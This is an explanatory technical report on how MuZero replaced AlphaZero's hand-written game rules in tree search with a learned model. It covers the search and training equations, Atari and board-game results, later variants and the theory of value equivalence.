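# MuZero's learned model and the replacement of hand-given rules in search

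## What did AlphaZero's search take from the rules of the game?

MuZero is a game-playing program that the AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2019. Before each move, it looks ahead by building a tree of possible futures and comparing them. Its 2017 predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead in much the same way in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it computed the futures with a hand-written program that contained the rules of each game. MuZero predicts them with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training.

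### The parts of the problem

AlphaZero and MuZero both use reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts with an environment, receives rewards, and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the long term (Rhodes, 2020, lecture course *CS 181V*). The environment is the real game or system in which the agent acts. A state is the situation at one moment, which in chess includes the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and which castling moves remain open. An action is a move. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. In board games it is zero until the end, when a win gives +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A policy assigns a probability to each action in a state. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, which in chess is the expected result of the game.

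Lecture slides from Harvard University define a two-player game by its states, the actions available in each state, the dynamics (which state follows from which action), a maximum length and a score at the final state. A rules engine is a hand-written program that implements such a definition. It returns the legal actions, the exact next state, and whether the game has ended. The usual term in research papers is "simulator", which covers any program that imitates an environment, exactly or not.

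AlphaZero paired its rules engine with a neural network. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as (p, v) = f(s), where s is a position, p is a list of move probabilities, and v is an estimate of the final result. The engine produced all the positions but could not score an unfinished game, so the network evaluated them.

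### One pass of the search

AlphaZero chose its moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures and explores mostly the promising branches. In training, it ran 800 passes down the tree for each move. The papers call each pass a simulation, but this report calls it a "search pass" to avoid confusion with the simulator.

**Selection.** A pass starts at the root, which is the current position. At every position already in the tree it follows the move with the highest score:

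score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C(s) × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- N(s, a) counts the earlier passes that took move a from position s, and N(s) counts the passes through s as a whole.
- Q(s, a) is the average value that those passes brought back, seen from the side of the player to move. For an untried move it is 0.
- P(s, a) is the policy prior, the network's first guess at how likely the search is to choose the move.
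- C(s) = log((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25. It starts at 1.25 and has crept up to only about 1.29 after 800 passes.

The Q term favours moves that have done well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly, but it shrinks as a move gets more visits. Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, points out that DeepMind published no experiments to support the two constants.

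**Expansion.** The pass eventually takes a move that no earlier pass has taken from that position. The rules engine computes the resulting position, and the search adds it to the tree as a new node, with one branch for each legal move.

**Evaluation.** The network receives the new position and returns move probabilities p, which become the priors on the new branches, and a value v. Older forms of MCTS had no network at this step. According to the documentation of OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, a public implementation, standard MCTS gets its values from random playouts and gives all moves the same prior. A playout runs to the end of the game, so the older method relied on the rules engine even more.

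**Backup.** The search passes the value v back up the path to the root. It adds one visit to each move on the path and adds v to the move's running total or subtracts it, depending on which player made the move. A move's Q is therefore the mean of all the evaluations below it. Silver and colleagues suggest that this averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas alpha-beta search, the standard method of chess programs, carries the largest errors up to the root. All of these errors are in the evaluations, since the game engine guarantees that the positions are correct.

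After the last pass AlphaZero counts the visits to each move at the root. In matches it plays the most visited move; in the opening phase of a training game it draws a move at random in proportion to the visits, for variety. The finished game then supplies the training data. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, π is the share of visits that each move received, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The network thus learns to predict both the result and the outcome of the search. This works because, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues observe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on the earlier program AlphaGo Zero, the search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw network does. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

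### Where the search used the rules

The MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), has an appendix comparing MuZero with AlphaZero. It lists three places where AlphaZero's search used knowledge of the rules.

AlphaZero's search took the next state from the rules. Whenever the search followed a move, the game engine computed the resulting position, so every node in the tree, however deep, was a position that could arise in a real game.

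AlphaZero's search used the rules to determine which moves were available at every node, including those many moves ahead. The network has a fixed set of outputs, one for every move that could ever occur in the game, and most of those moves are illegal in any given position. The search used the game engine's list of legal moves as a mask, setting the probability of every other move to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one.

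AlphaZero's search used the rules to recognize the end of a game. When a simulation reached a finished position, the search stopped following that line and used the game engine's score instead of the network's estimate.

MuZero replaced all of this with a single learned model.

### A win one move away

A small game makes the three uses visible. A textbook chapter titled *AlphaZero* uses three-in-a-row on a board of nine squares, where Black plays 5, White 4, Black 1, White 7, and Black then wins on 9. Stop before the last move:

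```
B 2 3
W B 6
W 8 9
```

Black is to move and needs square 9 to complete the diagonal 1–5–9. The engine returns the following at some of the nodes the search might visit.

| Node | Legal actions | Game over? | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, Black to move | 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 | No | Network |
| Black 2 | 3, 6, 8, 9 | No | Network |
| Black 9 | None | Yes, Black wins | Engine: +1 for Black |
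| Black 2, White 9 | 3, 6, 8 | No | Network |
| Black 2, White 9, Black 3 | None | Yes, Black wins | Engine: +1 for Black |

Suppose the untrained network gives each of the nine squares a probability of 1/9 and every position a value of 0. The mask removes the four occupied squares, which leaves 0.2 for each of the other five. On the first pass all the scores are equal. Suppose the search tries square 2 and the network returns 0. The untried squares then score 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25, and square 2 scores half that. If the second pass tries square 9, the engine reports that the game is over and Black has won, so +1 goes up the tree. On the third pass square 9 scores about 1.18 and an untried square 0.35. The search keeps returning to square 9 until the nineteenth pass, by which point square 9 has 17 of the 18 visits. The untried squares now score 1.061 and square 9 scores 1.059, so the search tries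 one of the untried squares.

The network did not help the search find the win, because every number it returned was the same. The search found the win through the engine's score for the finished game. Such scores also allowed AlphaZero to start from random parameters, because they are the only information about good and bad play that does not depend on the network.

Now consider an illegal line, with Black playing on square 4, on top of White's stone. The untrained network rated that move exactly as highly as the winning one. It still cannot enter the tree. In the outline of the program that erenon (2018) posted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, the search creates branches only for moves on the engine's list, so there is no branch to square 4 for a pass to follow. The random noise that AlphaZero adds at the root, to make it try unusual moves, falls only on branches that already exist. The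 check repeats further down: once Black has played on 2, that square is missing from White's list. Nor can White reply after Black has won on 9, because a finished game has no legal moves. (The outline simplifies one thing. It calls the network even on finished positions, where the real program used the engine's score.)

### What else the designers supplied

The 2017 paper's own list of the domain knowledge in AlphaZero is longer because it covers the network and the training games as well as the search.

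Much of what AlphaZero's search took from the rules concerns how positions are encoded. In chess, the network receives a position as a stack of 119 8-by-8 grids. Each of the last eight positions takes up 14 grids: six for each player's types of piece and two that record repetitions. Seven more grids hold the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Someone who knew the rules had to choose these grids, since the placement of the pieces alone does not show whether a king may still castle or how close the game is to a draw.

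The designers also had to encode the moves. For chess, they gave each of the 64 squares 73 ways to move a piece away from it: 56 along the lines of a queen, 8 knight's jumps, and 9 for pawns that promote to something other than a queen. This gives 4,672 possible outputs for chess. Shogi has 11,259 and Go has 362, including the pass. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, and the final result was almost identical, though training was slightly slower.

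The remaining items are smaller. The designers scaled the noise at the root to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also cut off overlong games, at 512 moves for chess and shogi and 722 for Go in erenon's outline. The program counted an overlong chess or shogi game as a draw and scored an overlong Go game by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are precise enough for a computer to apply. The draw at move 512 was the designers' choice rather than a rule of chess, and the network learned from it as it did from any other result.

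AlphaZero had no opening book, endgame tables or hand-set piece values, all of which the strongest chess programs of the time relied on. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against the champion program Stockfish. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design can be both general and strong.

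### The engine that plans and the environment that referees

AlphaZero used the rules of the game in two ways, and the same code handled both. It used them to plan inside the search tree, and it used them to run the actual game by accepting the chosen move, updating the board, detecting the end of the game and scoring the result.

In Erenon's outline, each pass of the search starts by copying the current game to "scratch_game" and then tries out moves on the copy. The real game advances by one move only after all 800 passes are done, so the engine makes at least 800 moves on copies for every move in the real game. The result z in the training loss comes from the real game, while the +1 at square 9 in the example came from a copy.

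The search's copy of the game runs the same code as the real game, so any sequence of moves that is legal in the tree is also legal on the board and leads to the same result.

MuZero's search does not use a copy of the game's rules, but an outside environment still applies them to the actual game. Rhodes notes that MuZero still receives the legal moves in the current position from outside, along with whether the game is over and who won. The code outline that ipsec posted for a later variant, *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, has a separate component called "Environment". The program requests the legal moves from it once, at the root, before the search begins, and sends it a single action after the search has finished. The search itself makes no calls to the environment.

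## How does MuZero plan without being given the rules?

MuZero has no rules engine to call during its search, so its network has to predict what follows from each move as well as evaluate the outcome.

### Three functions in place of the rules engine

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions:

```
s_0       =  h(o_1, ..., o_t)
r_k, s_k  =  g(s_(k-1), a_k)
p_k, v_k  =  f(s_k)
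```

Once per search, the representation function h turns the observations o up to the present time t, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a hidden state s_0, a list of numbers standing for the current position. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities p and a value v, just as AlphaZero's network does with a board. The index k counts imagined moves, so s_3 is the hidden state three imagined moves after the real position.

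In chess, a hidden state consists of 256 grids of 8 by 8, or 16,384 numbers. Atari 2600 video games, on which MuZero was also tested, need more compression. For these games, h shrinks the last 32 colour images of the screen, each 96 by 96 pixels, to 256 grids of 6 by 6. It also receives the last 32 actions, because a joystick movement, unlike a board move, may not visibly change the screen. To pass a Go move to g, the program adds one more grid to the hidden state, with a 1 where the stone goes and 0 everywhere else. A chess move takes eight grids, which record the square the piece leaves, the square it reaches and any promotion. One of the eight records whether the destination is on the board, since the fixed list of 4,672 chess moves includes some that run off the edge.

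Training evaluates a hidden state only by the rewards, values and move probabilities that the network computes from it, an approach related to a property called value equivalence. The hidden state does not have to match the real position or contain enough information to redraw it, and no designer decided what its numbers mean. The function g is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always give the same result, which suits chess but not a game with dice.

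The idea of training a model only on what planning needs is older than MuZero. The predictron, which Silver and others published in 2017, learned an abstract model whose predicted rewards added up to the right value. The model had no actions, so it could evaluate a situation but not choose what to do. In the same year, Oh, Singh and Lee published value prediction networks, which added actions and a simple lookahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues call these networks perhaps the closest forerunner of MuZero. The networks did not predict a policy, so only the values guided their search. MuZero added the policy and AlphaZero's tree search.

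### Training on recorded play

MuZero generates its training data by playing, with a search before every move. For each move it stores the observation, the action, the reward u from the environment, the share of visits π that the search gave each action, and the search's estimate ν of the position's value. For board games, it keeps the latest million games.

A training step picks a stored position and gives the observations up to that point to h. The network gets no observations after that. The program applies g five times, each time to its own previous output, using the five actions that MuZero actually played next. This is called unrolling, and the number of steps, K, was 5 in all the experiments. At the starting state and after each of the five steps, f predicts move probabilities and a value. The program then compares all the predictions with the record:

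```
loss  =  sum over k = 0..5 of [ policy loss(π_(t+k), p_k) + value loss(z_(t+k), v_k) ]
       + sum over k = 1..5 of   reward loss(u_(t+k), r_k)
       + c‖θ‖²
```

The reward sum starts at index 1 because the representation function h does not predict a reward. The 2019 preprint starts it at 0, which Schrittwieser and colleagues corrected in the supplement to the 2020 *Nature* version.

The policy target is the share of search visits each action received at that point in the real game, as in AlphaZero. The reward target is the reward the environment returned. Board games have no intermediate rewards, so MuZero omits the reward loss for them.

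The value target z depends on the kind of game. In board games it is the final result. An Atari game can last half an hour, so MuZero adds up ten real rewards and then uses the search's estimate for the rest:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ⁹u_(t+10) + γ¹⁰ν_(t+10)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.997, which makes each reward count slightly less than one received a step earlier. After ten steps the factor is still 0.97, so the program's own estimate makes up a large part of its target. The target also includes real rewards, which keep that estimate consistent with the game.

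Atari scores range from 21 in Pong to more than a million in Atlantis. MuZero compresses them with a function close to a square root and predicts a probability for each whole number from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7, for example, becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. Julian Schrittwieser, the MuZero paper's lead author, explains in a comment under *MuZero Intuition* (2020) that this keeps the strength of the training signal from depending on the size of the score.

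Unrolling matters because the search also feeds g its own output. If training tested only single steps from real observations, small errors in the first hidden state could ruin the second without affecting the loss. With unrolling, an error in the fifth prediction changes the parameters of every function that contributed to it, including h, so h learns to keep a detail of the present position, such as the right to castle, even if it only makes a difference several moves later. To stop the imagined steps from dominating the training, the program divides their losses by five and halves the error signal each time it passes back through g. A search can still run deeper than five moves, into hidden states that training never compared with a real game.

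### What replaced each use of the rules

Each node in MuZero's tree holds a hidden state that g has computed, not a board position, and this state need not correspond to any position that could occur in the game.

MuZero still applies a legal-move mask at the root, as AlphaZero did, but it uses no mask below the root. Each new node there gets a branch for every action in the game's fixed list, or 4,672 branches in chess. In the three-in-a-row position from the previous section, after Black played on 2, AlphaZero's search had branches only for White's replies on 3, 6, 8 and 9. MuZero's search would have branches for all nine squares, including the one Black had just taken.

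Below the root, only the policy prior keeps the search away from illegal moves. The mask at the root stops the search from visiting an illegal first move, so every stored policy target gives illegal moves a probability of exactly zero. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict them. But its probabilities only come close to zero, so a simulation can still follow an illegal branch. If one does, the dynamics function g returns a reward and a hidden state as usual, but training has never tested these outputs because no recorded game contains such a move.

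MuZero's search, unlike AlphaZero's, does not stop when it reaches the end of a game. It uses the network's predicted value there, as it does elsewhere, and later passes can continue beyond the end. To make this harmless, training treats the end of a game as an absorbing state, which repeats forever whatever the players do, so the network should keep predicting the same value. ipsec's *MuZero pseudocode*, a copy of the program outline released with the paper, instead counts the result as the reward for the last move and sets the value target to zero from then on. Either way, the position before the last move has the same total value.

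The change makes search less useful at the start of training. In the three-in-a-row example, AlphaZero's search found the win on square 9 even with an untrained network. The untrained network in ipsec's outline returns a value of 0 and a reward of 0 for everything, so a pass through square 9 returns the same 0 as a pass through any other square. MuZero has to finish real games and train on their results before its search can recognize a win.

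### One search pass with numbers

Suppose MuZero is playing an Atari game and a pass goes two steps down the tree. The search first follows action a_1 from the root s_0. Earlier passes have already tried this action, so the search looks up the hidden state s_1 and the reward r_1 = 0 in a table. It then takes the untried action a_2 from s_1. It calls g, which returns a reward r_2 = 1 and a new hidden state s_2, and then calls f, which returns move probabilities and a value of 10. Each pass calls g and f at most once, so a pass takes about as much computation as in AlphaZero.

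The search adds s_2 to the tree, with one branch per action, and passes the result back up. The estimate for an action is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

- a_2 is worth 1 + 0.997 × 10 = 10.97.
- a_1 is worth 0 + 0.997 × 10.97 = 10.94.

The search updates its running averages with these figures. If three earlier passes through a_1 had averaged 10.5, the new average would be (3 × 10.5 + 10.94) / 4 = 10.61.

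The equations in the preprint instead update the average for action a_k with a sum that starts at reward r_(k+1), which leaves out the reward for a_k itself. Read literally, they make a_2 worth 10 and a_1 worth 10.97. Such an error could change the choice of action. Suppose a rival to a_2 earns no reward and leads to a state worth 10.5. Its correct estimate is 0.997 × 10.5 = 10.47, which is less than a_2's correct 10.97, so a_2 is better. The printed equations give 10.5 for the rival and 10 for a_2, so the rival would rank higher.

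The slip seems to be confined to the printed equations. The outline ipsec posted stores the same numbers as the preprint, 10 at s_2 and 10.97 at s_1, but treats them as state values. When the search compares actions, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, which restores the missing reward. The formula in *MuZero Intuition* does the same.

An early copy of the backup code, which davidADSP (2019) posted within two weeks of the preprint, has a different fault. It works down from the root instead of up from the new node. In the example it would store 10 at the root, 9.97 at s_1 and 9.94 at s_2, and none of these values would include the reward of 1. The later outline reverses the order. The fault would make no difference in board games, because the discount is 1 and there are no intermediate rewards.

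Before using a value estimate to choose a branch, MuZero rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far in the tree. Without this step, the estimates in a game with scores in the thousands would outweigh the policy prior in the selection formula. If the lowest value so far were 9 and the highest 11, an estimate of 10.94 would become 0.97. The rest of the formula, including its two constants, is the same as AlphaZero's.

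### What the designers still supply

DeepMind announced the *Nature* paper by saying that MuZero masters its games "without needing to be told the rules". The announcement, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), also includes a chart in which each successive DeepMind program is given less prior knowledge, and MuZero is given none. However, the program outline contains more prior knowledge than the chart shows.

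| What MuZero receives | Form | Where the program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Action set | A fixed list of moves for each board game; 18 actions in Atari | Every node |
| Turn order | Which player moves next after any series of moves | Every node |
| Encoding of actions | Grids for origin, destination, promotion and so on | Every call to g |
| Range of values | −1 to 1 in board games | Every node, for rescaling |
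| Legal moves | A list for the current position | Root only |
| Encoding of positions | Board grids or screen images | Root, as input to h |
| Rewards | Points in Atari; win, draw or loss in board games | Training |
| End of the game | A signal from the environment, plus a maximum length | Real games |

Turn order, the item most easily overlooked, is a rule of the game that the search uses at every depth to decide which player a value favours. A comment in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) notes that two players alternate in backgammon, while the same player always moves in the number puzzle 2048. The range of values matters less. According to a comment in ipsec's outline, it is not strictly necessary and is included to reproduce AlphaZero's behaviour in board games.

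Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero's chess network the last 100 positions as input, up from eight in AlphaZero, so that it could predict draws correctly. AlphaZero's rules engine declared draws inside the search tree, but MuZero has no engine there, so its network must predict them. Some draws depend on a long stretch of the game. Under the fifty-move rule, for example, a game is drawn if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which adds up to 100 positions. For Go and shogi, they kept the input at eight positions.

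MuZero also needs a real environment to train in, and for a board game this is a rules engine. In Mononofu's outline, which carries a DeepMind copyright notice, the Environment class has the description "Implements the rules of the environment."

The phrase "without needing to be told the rules" is right about an important part of the game but goes too far as a description of the whole program. The search is not given rules for how a knight moves, what a capture does to the board or what counts as checkmate, so the network has to infer the consequences from play. But MuZero learns its board games by playing them in a program that applies the rules. Schrittwieser has played down the role of the list of legal moves, writing under *MuZero Intuition* that MuZero can also work where illegal moves are permitted, because it learns that they lead to low values. Even then, the environment would have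 to recognize an illegal move and penalize it. The phrase fits Atari better, since those games have a single player and the input is little more than the picture on the screen.

### Results in 2019 and 2020

For the board games, DeepMind trained MuZero for a million steps, using 1,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to play games and 16 to train the network. It then rated MuZero against AlphaZero, giving both programs 800 passes per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where it used a smaller network at each node, with 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20. These blocks are repeated groups of layers that do most of the computing. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that hidden states may store the results of earlier computation, so that each further use of g deepens the analysis of a position instead of restarting it. They did not test this explanation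 separately.

The Atari benchmark has 57 games. Scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and a human tester at 100. The main competitors were model-free programs that learn which actions are good without predicting their results.

| Program | Median score | Mean score | Frames of play per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% | 20 billion |
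| LASER (model-free) | 431% | Not given | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731.1% | 2,168.9% | 200 million |

MuZero's median score is only modestly higher than R2D2's, but MuZero needed about half as much play and scored higher in 42 of the 57 games. Reanalyze is a version of MuZero for when play is scarce. It repeats the search on stored positions with the newest network, which yields better policy targets without new play. According to the preprint, 80% of training updates used these fresh targets, while DeepMind's announcement describes replanning past episodes 90% of the time.

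MuZero's median score does not reflect its complete failure in some games. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it scored below the human tester in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, against 4,753 for the human, and in Solaris and Skiing it did worse than random play. These figures contradict *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, which credits MuZero with superhuman performance across all 57 games. DeepMind (2020) itself noted, when it introduced a later program called Agent57, that MuZero and R2D2 were far below human level on the hardest games. Montezuma's Revenge requires a great deal of exploration before the player scores any points. A reward model trained only on play that never scored has no example of a reward to learn from, so searching with it is unlikely to help.

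Results also varied between training runs. Ten runs on the game Q\*bert had an average score of about 237,000 and a standard deviation of about 193,000, while the main results table lists 72,276. Comparing scores from a single run on a single game is therefore weak evidence, though an overall lead in 42 games is less likely to be due to luck.

One experiment tried to isolate the contribution of search and the learned model. DeepMind kept the network size and amount of training the same, but replaced MuZero's loss with the model-free method that R2D2 uses and removed the search. On Ms. Pac-Man, this version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score. DeepMind conjectured that the policies produced by search are better training targets, but the experiment covered only one game.

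### Later versions

Most of MuZero's successors removed one of its restrictions. MuZero gives each node a branch for every action, which is impossible for a robot arm that can move by any amount. Sampled MuZero, by Hubert and colleagues in 2021, draws a limited number of actions at each node and searches over those. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) uses this method for continuous actions and introduces MuZero Unplugged, which can learn entirely from a fixed collection of recorded play, without a live environment, by repeating searches on the recordings. The paper also reports a higher median Atari score at 200 million frames, 1,006.4%.

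Stochastic MuZero (2022) handles chance by splitting the dynamics function in two. One part predicts the situation just after the player's action, before any dice are rolled, and the other takes a chance outcome and predicts the next state. In Mononofu's outline, the network sorts chance events into 32 codes it learns itself, and the search draws one at random according to the predicted probabilities. Because the network learns the codes, the environment does not have to supply a list of possible dice rolls.

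Gumbel MuZero, by Danihelka and colleagues in the same year, changed how the search picks actions at the root so that even a few passes can be expected to improve on the network's initial choice of action. The original MuZero had already learned to play Ms. Pac-Man with six passes per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, but its search did not guarantee an expected improvement.

EfficientZero (2021) reduced the amount of play needed for training. Among other changes, it adds a loss that compares each predicted hidden state with the one that h computes from the real next observation. According to *World Models*, EfficientZero averaged 194.3% of human performance on an Atari benchmark that allows two hours of play per game. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, also handles continuous actions and beat DreamerV3, a leading program that learns from imagined play, in 50 of 66 tasks.

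Researchers were still developing this design in 2026. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains a single model on Atari, simulated robot control and text adventures. Its search still uses 50 passes and the two constants from AlphaZero's selection formula. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add several nodes to the tree at once instead of computing each hidden state from the one before. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2 but organizes the hidden state by the objects in a scene. It also warns that model errors can make the search's value estimates less accurate early in training. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (October 2026) examines the computation needed to plan with a world model and ways to reduce the search.

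Tree search is now one of several planning methods. *World Models* describes a second main approach for continuous control, in which a program samples whole sequences of actions, evaluates them with the learned model and carries out the start of the best one before planning again. MuZero's way of learning also no longer leads on Atari. In 2025 Google DeepMind published Disco57, a learning rule discovered by an automated process rather than designed by a person. Notes on the paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) report that Disco57 outperformed the earlier hand-designed rules on Atari.

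## What must the learned model get right, and what may it leave out?

MuZero's hidden states can leave out parts of the real position without harming planning, as long as the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities remain accurate. The theory of value equivalence defines which omissions are harmless.

### Value equivalence

Schrittwieser and colleagues used the term for a simple requirement: from the same real state, a series of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general definition. It rests on the Bellman operator, a standard calculation that looks one step ahead:

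```
T_π v(s)  =  E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S') ]
```

Here π is a policy, A is the action it picks in state s, r is the reward, S' is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The function v assigns each state a number, which need not be the state's true value. The operator adds the expected reward to the discounted average of v over the possible next states. Repeated updates converge to the true value of π from any starting v.

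A learned model has its own rewards and next states, so it has its own operator, written T̃. Given a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

```
T̃_π v  =  T_π v      for every π in Π and every v in V
```

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 6. With γ = 0.9, the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, gives the same 5.5, even though the action never leads to that state. If V also contains a function that assigns 0 to the first two states and 1 to the third, the environment's update for that function is 1 and the model's is 1.9, so the model no longer matches the environment for every function in V.

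Each policy added to Π or function added to V can rule out more models. If Π contains every policy and V every function, only a perfect model of the environment remains. In an environment with 100 states and known rewards, 100 suitably different functions and one policy per action are enough to determine every transition probability. The theory is therefore useful only if a designer can work with much smaller sets.

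The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues proved that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it does not factor in how the planner will use the model. They compared maximum likelihood with value-equivalent training on small tasks, such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, using models of limited capacity. Value-equivalent training generally produced better policies, especially when capacity was very limited.

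### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves open which functions to put in V. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the same group removed that choice. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value in every state:

```
ṽ_π  =  v_π      for every π in Π
```

Many different models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. All of them are safe to plan with, because if every policy has the same value in the model and the environment, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Π only needs to contain all the deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. Without further information about the problem, this gives the largest class of models that guarantees optimal planning. If Π omitted a deterministic policy that happened to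 be the only optimal one, a model could undervalue it and lead the planner to choose a worse one.

A model can give correct values even when some of its moves are wrong. Grimm and colleagues followed the environment's optimal policy inside one proper value-equivalent model of a small grid of rooms. The resulting paths included many diagonal steps, which the environment forbids, but these errors cancelled out in the values and so did not harm planning.

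### A vase in the corridor

Suppose a robot has to reach an exit through one of two corridors. Its first action chooses the left or right corridor, its second takes it past the middle, and its third takes it out, for a reward of 10. A vase stands in the middle of the right corridor, and the robot breaks it if it goes that way. With γ = 0.9, both routes are worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

A model can treat the corridors as one by predicting the same hidden state after "left" and "right", and still predict the correct rewards for every series of actions. The state consists of the robot's distance from the exit, x, and everything else, y, which here means the corridor and the condition of the vase. By a result in the 2021 paper, if the value of every policy in Π depends only on x, some proper value-equivalent models hold y constant. One of them would predict "left corridor, vase whole" after every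 action.

A policy that stops the robot for good once the vase is broken shows why the condition on Π matters. In the real right corridor this policy gets no reward, but in the model the vase never breaks, so the policy's value appears to be 8.1. The model is therefore not in the class for all deterministic policies, and the general guarantee of optimal planning does not cover it. Planning with the model is still optimal in this example, because the model predicts the right rewards for every sequence of actions and nothing in the corridors happens by chance.

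Now let the reward depend on the vase.

| Reward | Left | Right | Where the model must tell the corridors apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the exit | 8.1 | 8.1 | Nowhere |
| 10 at the exit, −4 when the vase breaks | 8.1 | 4.5 | Until the robot has passed the vase |
| 10 at the exit, or 6 if the vase is broken | 8.1 | 4.86 | All the way to the exit |

In the second row, a model that represents both corridors as one has to predict a single reward for the middle step. If half the recorded walks went each way, the prediction with the smallest squared error is −2, and both routes appear to be worth 6.3, so the search has no basis for choosing left. Training can reduce the error only by giving the two corridors different hidden states. Once the robot has received the penalty, the model can drop the information about the vase. In the third row, it has to keep that information until the robot reaches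 the exit.

Value equivalence allows a model to leave out the vase but does not require it to. If MuZero's representation function receives an image that includes the vase, the hidden state may keep some information about it. But no part of the training loss depends on that information, so the model might not contain what the search would need to apply a rule against broken vases added later.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested a similar change of reward in *Not All Errors Matter*. In their grid world, an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. They built models from the true rules and added noise to chosen parts of the predicted state. With noise on a colour that made no difference to the task, the agent still succeeded 97% of the time. They then changed the task so that the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard, and success with the same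 model fell to 82%. Noise on a feature that remained irrelevant did no harm, even though that model's total error was slightly larger.

A model's total error is a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it. In the original task, Wang and colleagues compared two models whose total errors differed by 1%. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were on irrelevant features, and 37% of the time with the model whose errors were mostly on relevant ones. The planner in these tests had an exact table of state values, which MuZero does not have.

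### How much MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues connected the theory to MuZero by analysing a simplified version of its loss:

```
loss(s_t)  =  sum over k = 0..K of [ (V_(t+k) − v_k)² + (u_(t+k) − r_k)² ]
```

V is the value target, u is the real reward, and v_k and r_k are the model's predictions after k imagined steps. They proved that

```
C × (average loss)  ≥  ‖ v_π − T̃_π^K v_π ‖²
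```

The right-hand side is the squared proper value-equivalence error for the policy π that collected the data. It measures how far K updates under the model move the policy's true value, and it is zero if the model values π correctly. The loss is an upper bound on this error, so pushing the loss towards zero pushes the error towards zero.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The loss uses squared errors, whereas MuZero predicts probabilities over a range of values in Atari.
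- The policy loss plays no part.
- The search's value estimate, which supplies part of the target, equals the network's own estimate.
- The largest value error in any state is less than g times the typical error in the states that π visits, for some constant g.
- The states come from the long-run behaviour of a single policy.

The bound is also loose. Its constant is C = a(a + K + 2), where a = γ^K (g + γ^n) / (1 − γ^n) and n is the number of real rewards in the value target. MuZero's Atari settings are K = 5, n = 10 and γ = 0.997. Even if g were 1, its lowest possible value, C would be about 4,760, so an average loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the squared error is below about 48. For board games, MuZero sets γ to 1, which makes the denominator zero, so the proof does not apply.

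A more serious gap is that the bound covers only the policy that collected the data, while the guarantee of optimal planning assumes the model is right about every deterministic policy. Search is useful because it can find a better policy, and the bound does not cover the model's predictions about that one. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that trained models are less accurate for policies further from the one that collected the data. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by storing past policies with their value estimates and training the model on those as well, which slightly improved the median Atari score over 500 million frames.

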